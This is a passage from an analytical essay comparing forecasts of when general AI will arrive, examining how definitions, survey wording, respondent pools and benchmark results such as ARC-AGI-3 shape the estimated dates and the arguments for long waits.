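Even if every detail were right, the stories are selected, because an expert who correctly says that something is fifty years away doesn't make a good anecdote. People don't retell the many correct remarks from the 19th century that powered flight was a long way off. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, writing that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. His point is that the prediction sounds the same whether it is right or wrong.

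Anecdotes can't show whether experts are as likely to say "decades away" when a breakthrough is close as when it really is decades away. Suppose they say it 90% of the time when the breakthrough is decades away and 50% of the time when it is close. Hearing them say it would then be weak evidence, raising the odds of a long wait by a factor of 1.8. To estimate the real percentages, someone would have to collect what experts said about many technologies at many dates, including technologies that never arrived. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The attempt yielded little of value, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to check.

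Yudkowsky tried to get around this by asking for predictions that could be checked soon. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that general intelligence was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, one said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. Another chose *Winograd schemas*, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader needs common sense to know what "it" refers to. Programs were then getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%. Both predictions seem to have held, although a model trained on text reached 90% on Winograd schemas in the middle of 2019, only months after the two years ran out.

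## Testing a claim that general intelligence is decades away

Forecasts of general intelligence now range from 2028 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they also have different tasks in mind, so it helps to check what each one expects a machine to do before comparing their dates.

### Current forecasts

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covered 1,580 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal.

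The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to submit one. The AI Futures Project forecasts with a mathematical model of AI progress, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a date from one of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) summarises an October 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave his latest estimate.

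| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a Turing test and a school mathematics exam | August 2028 |
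| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a system on sale beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk job, for at most five times the cost | 2050 |
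| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Apart from Hassabis's, each date is a median, the year by which the forecaster or group thought the chance had reached 50%.

### How much the definitions explain

Narrower achievements tend to have earlier dates. A company could depend on AI for its software while robots still fail to hang up mugs. But definitions don't explain the whole spread, because a harder achievement sometimes has an earlier date. AI Impacts asked about every task, which should include physical work such as plumbing, and the median was 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute left out physical work, and its experts' median was eight years later.

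Some of that difference also comes from the wording. AI Impacts asked what machines could do, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that a commercial product had passed. An expert might expect the product in 2045 but think most of the panel would not agree until 2050. Such questions are easy to misreport. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss an error the institute made, and later corrected, in reporting an earlier question about what the panel would agree on.

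The 2050 date is also conditional on the event happening before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't makes the date later. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall date is about 2057. This is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers.

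The strangest gap is between the two dates from AI Impacts. On its website, it defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the same thing for every occupation. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. But the researchers' median date for jobs was 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the survey team says the reason for such a large gap is unclear, though the wording may contribute.

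*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was more than 69 years in the 2023 round. It also shows how easily definitions get mixed up, because it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do *most* human professions as well as a *typical* person. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

Forecasts also depend on who answers. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Metaculus seems to have the opposite bias. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, and that the site's harder definition is too strict in requiring a robot and too loose in not requiring long projects or new scientific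 ideas. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave only a 25% chance that it would be met by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT came out, which may explain some of the difference.

### Dates that move

The AI Impacts median for every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. By August the group's dates were slightly earlier still, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The title of a November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts the "intelligence explosion" in 2027. That term refers to AI systems rapidly improving AI, which is a different event from any in the table.

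A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year already has a reason to move it now. The dates from AI Impacts have repeatedly moved earlier, which suggests that researchers have been slow to take account of progress. The expert panel's forecast for software provides a small check on this. In April 2026 its median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May the research organisation METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened. Experts who underestimated progress on software may also underestimate it in other work, but this result doesn't show that they do.

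Hassabis has shortened his estimate especially quickly. He told Axios in December 2025 that general intelligence could be five to ten years away, said around 2030 in May 2026, and by October was saying two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that reports of his earlier estimates differ. He has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, which is a reason to give his exact years less weight.

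Hassabis may also have changed what he is predicting. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the definition of general intelligence that Hassabis gave at Davos in January. It included everything the human mind can do, such as inventing a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill up to the level of elite athletes. He put that five to ten years away. If the October date still includes physical skill, robots that fail most household tasks on shared tests would have to match elite athletes within two or three years. If it doesn't, some of the change in his forecast comes from using a narrower definition.

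### Dates, methods and impossibility

Yann LeCun, Andrej Karpathy and Gary Marcus are well-known sceptics, but their recent statements don't put general intelligence decades away. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, LeCun said that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He also said that AI smarter than people will probably emerge, though not within three years, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that general intelligence was about a decade away, partly because models can't yet keep learning after training. In his post about Hassabis, Marcus says there will be no general intelligence "this decade", which still allows for it by 2035.

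LeCun's claim is mainly about method. So is a widely cited result from a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question didn't cover when general intelligence would arrive, and someone who thinks a new method is necessary might expect one next year or next century.

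In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when they expected general intelligence and whether it would take a fundamental discovery. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said general intelligence already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, for a total of 66%. But 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. Since the two groups add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the researchers must have held both views. The sample is small, but these researchers evidently saw no contradiction in expecting a fundamental discovery soon.

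Someone who thinks general intelligence is impossible shouldn't also say that it is decades away, because that implies it will arrive. The computer scientist Peter Denning argues in a 2026 book that machines can't reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, every date in the table is wrong, including 2098. Showing that general intelligence is impossible requires identifying something about machines that no amount of research could change, so neglect by today's researchers is irrelevant. In the Cybernews poll, 3.9% said general intelligence could not be achieved. The panel's 20% chance that the event doesn't happen before 2100 reflects the views of both people who think it impossible and people who expect a long wait.

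### Six questions to ask

Somebody who says that general intelligence is decades away should be able to answer six questions.

1. **What would count as general intelligence?** The answer should name tasks and a standard, and say whether physical work is included.
2. **Which ability is missing?** It should be something a tester could look for. "Real understanding" is too vague unless the person says what a system without it will get wrong.
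3. **Why is that ability necessary?** People may have it without needing it for the task, or a machine may be able to do the task another way.
4. **Is anyone working on it, and are the results improving?** The best evidence is scores on the same test at different times.
5. **How long do problems like this take?** The comparison should include problems that people solved quickly as well as famous ones that remain open.
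6. **What would change your mind?** The answer should describe something that could happen within a few years and that the person doesn't expect.

The strength of the grounding argument depends on how general intelligence is defined. A robot's failure to insert a charger is strong evidence that something is missing if the term covers every task, but weak evidence that general intelligence is far off if it means doing desk jobs, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it.

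Anyone who argues that general intelligence is decades away because AI lacks grounding has to say which kind of grounding they mean. The case that AI lacks an ability is strongest for sensorimotor grounding, because robots still struggle in unfamiliar homes. But it is hard to argue that desk work requires this kind of grounding, since text-only models do much of that work and training on images has added little to what models know. One can argue that all real thought needs referential grounding, but by most accounts lacking it wouldn't affect what a system can do, so its absence gives no reason to expect AI to fail.

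On the fourth question, the claim that nobody works on grounding is false, and the claim that the work makes no progress is true only for some senses of "grounding". On the sixth, a defender could say that the view that physical grounding is decades away would be refuted if a robot completed 90% of household tasks in homes it had never seen, on an independent test before 2030. A defender who gives no answer like that is relying on an impression.

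### Multiplying the premises

The argument has four premises, and it supports its conclusion only if all four are true. You could test it by estimating the probability of each premise, assuming the premises before it are true.

- General intelligence needs grounding: 0.7
- Current systems lack it: 0.6
- No current research addresses it: 0.2
- A problem that nobody works on takes decades to solve: 0.8

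The chance that the whole argument is sound is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.07.

The third figure lowers the product most, and 0.2 is generous given how much research exists. Someone could instead make the weaker claim that this research has made no progress, and might give that 0.5. They would then have to lower the fourth figure, because a problem that many people work on may not take as long. With 0.6 for the fourth figure, the product is about 0.13.

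Multiplying probabilities can make any argument look weak if you split it into enough steps. Four premises with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to only 0.66. The method is fair only when the conclusion depends on every step, as it does here.

A 7% chance that the argument is sound is not a 7% chance that general intelligence is decades away, because there may be other reasons for the wait. Write q for the chance that it is decades away if at least one premise is false. Then

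P(decades away) = 0.07 + 0.93 × q.

The total is about 26% if q is 0.2 and about 63% if q is 0.6. It depends most on q, and the grounding argument provides no evidence about q. A person who rejects the argument can therefore still reasonably expect a long wait if they have other grounds, such as the survey of every occupation or the slow progress of robots.

### Two clocks for an old problem

One common reason to expect a long wait for general intelligence is that researchers have already been trying for a long time. Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, so by 2026 it had been open for 36 years. That figure can be used in a simple calculation to estimate the remaining wait.

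Assume that the problem has a fixed chance r of being solved in each year, that nobody knows r, and that every value of r was equally plausible at the start. A problem with rate r stays open for T years with probability e^(−rT). Adding this up over all values of r gives 1/T, and doing the same for T + t years gives 1/(T + t). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that a problem already open for T years stays open for t more:

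T / (T + t).

With T = 36, this falls to one half when t is also 36, so the median remaining wait is 36 years. There is a one-in-four chance of a solution within 12 years and a one-in-four chance that it takes more than 108.

Now change one assumption. Suppose that the chance of success is constant for each unit of *work*, so that a year with a thousand researchers counts for more than a year with ten. The formula stays the same, but T and t now measure effort, and the median arrives when the total effort has doubled. If effort grows by 20% a year, most of the work so far is recent. Doubling the total takes about

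ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8 years.

| Yearly growth in effort | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36 years |
| 5% | 12 years |
| 10% | 7 years |
| 20% | 4 years |

The facts about grounding are the same in every row. Anyone who argues that 36 years without a solution means decades more is relying on the first row, and needs a reason to think that extra researchers don't help.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts online as TsviBT, gives a median estimate of about 2075 for the arrival of general intelligence in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023). He replies to the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that general intelligence was unusually likely to arrive soon because developers were increasing the computing power for AI so fast. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He thinks the scarce input is deep new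 ideas about intelligence, and that few people are looking for them. Adding researchers speeds up progress only a little, he argues, because many new researchers work on variations of existing methods and tend to think alike, and because some ideas have to wait for earlier ones. He called his numbers rough guesses, and in a later review said he still basically agreed with the post.

In the table's terms, he argues that useful effort on the main problem grows at about 5% or less, even if total effort grows at 20%. That may be right, but it needs evidence about what researchers are doing, which he doesn't measure.

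AI systems may instead raise the growth rate by doing some of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, with only general human supervision. It also mentions an automated system whose research paper passed peer review for a workshop. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, though these may take them days.

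TsviBT gives a reason why even large gains in one activity might not speed up research much. Suppose half the time on a research project goes to one activity, such as writing code, and the other half to activities that AI doesn't speed up. Cutting the coding from 50 hours to 1 shortens a 100-hour project to 51 hours. Cutting it further to six minutes shortens the project only to 50.1 hours. AI that writes code almost instantly would therefore only about double the speed of research, but it could speed it up much more if it also helped with the ideas.

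Neither the 36 years nor the 4 is a forecast, because both calculations use only the problem's age and an assumed growth rate, and ignore everything researchers have learned since 1990. The assumption that all rates are equally plausible is a convention, and it implies that somebody will eventually solve the problem. The choice of problem is also biased, because people discuss grounding partly because it stayed open, while problems from 1990 that were solved in three years no longer get attention. Finally, general intelligence might still need something else after grounding is solved, so it could arrive later.

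### Two lists of missing abilities

The forum list of six unsolved problems, from hierarchical planning to reliability, is better to test than the grounding argument because it names several abilities. Its writer thinks researchers are very unlikely to solve all six within five to ten years, and says that beyond that period nobody can tell whether general intelligence is 30 or 120 years away.

According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis gave a similar list of problems that researchers still had to solve in an April 2026 interview: continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. Continual learning is on both lists, and consistency is close to reliability. Yet Hassabis expects general intelligence in two or three years. A list of unsolved problems doesn't give a date without an estimate of how hard each one is.

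The forum list only partly answers the question about necessity. Continual learning looks essential, since an office worker who forgot everything each evening would be useless, but a company might get the same result by giving a model good notes and retraining it every few weeks. Researchers don't yet know how far this approach can replace continual learning. Data efficiency, also on the list, looks essential for learning a rare craft, but less so for accounting, where companies have plenty of records.

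Contrary to the claim, language models have made progress on at least one of the six. METR's figure doubled in 2026 from 1.5 hours to just over 3, and a model that reliably completes longer software projects must have improved at planning, reliability or both. Progress in learning from video has come mostly from other kinds of model, such as V-JEPA 2.1, which helped robots grasp objects more reliably than its predecessor did.

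### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The forum writer illustrates the lack of generalization with a system that can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests for almost exactly this weakness. It gives a system small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the system has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games.

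When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

The gain shows that a wide gap between people and machines on a well-designed test can mostly close in half a year. Anyone who took the 0.5% in March as proof that adapting to new situations was decades away would have been badly wrong about the test. The gain also counts against the claim that AI has made no progress on generalization, because the foundation keeps the scored games private and a model can't simply remember them.

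It doesn't show that general intelligence is equally close. A score can't rise above 100%, so nobody can extend the trend. Developers had also seen the format and could train on similar games, even without access to the ones in the test. The score also depends on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 37 points higher, at 99.9%, with a set-up that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is generally intelligent.

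The games are also easier to learn in than the physical world. The screen shows the system exactly what is there, the system has only a few possible moves, and the same move has the same effect every time. A robot handling a wet glass has none of these advantages. A company can run millions of practice games overnight, but a robot can make far fewer attempts with real glasses.

When a machine passes a test that people thought required general intelligence, they usually raise their opinion of the machine. TsviBT thinks they should also lower their estimate of how much intelligence the test requires. Both changes are reasonable, and how much of each to make depends on whether the system can do other things that normally go with the ability. A person who learns an unfamiliar game quickly can usually explain it to a friend and invent a variation, and testers could ask Astra to do both.

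Someone might make the second change every time, so that no success ever counts. Benson-Tilsen anticipated this problem. When commenters asked what would surprise him, he first said that naming something specific was frustrating, because developers can train a system to do well on any short, clearly defined task without giving it the underlying ability. He added that people often make sound judgments that they couldn't turn into the terms of a bet, such as whether a defendant acted intentionally.

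Pressed further, he said he would be surprised by an AI that independently came up with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as their own, by one that independently did insightful science, or by one that matched current language models after training on 300 times less data. He ruled out the shortcut of training a small model on the internal activity of a large one and counting only the small model's data.

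Some of his answers are easier to check than others. Developers can count training data, provided they include the data used to train any model they borrowed from. Whether a concept is interesting is a matter of opinion, but mathematicians already make such judgments when they referee papers, and a group of them could agree on a standard before seeing the machine's work. Hassabis's proposal, which he calls the Einstein test, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing would be astonishing, but failing would show little about general intelligence, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 derived the theory either.
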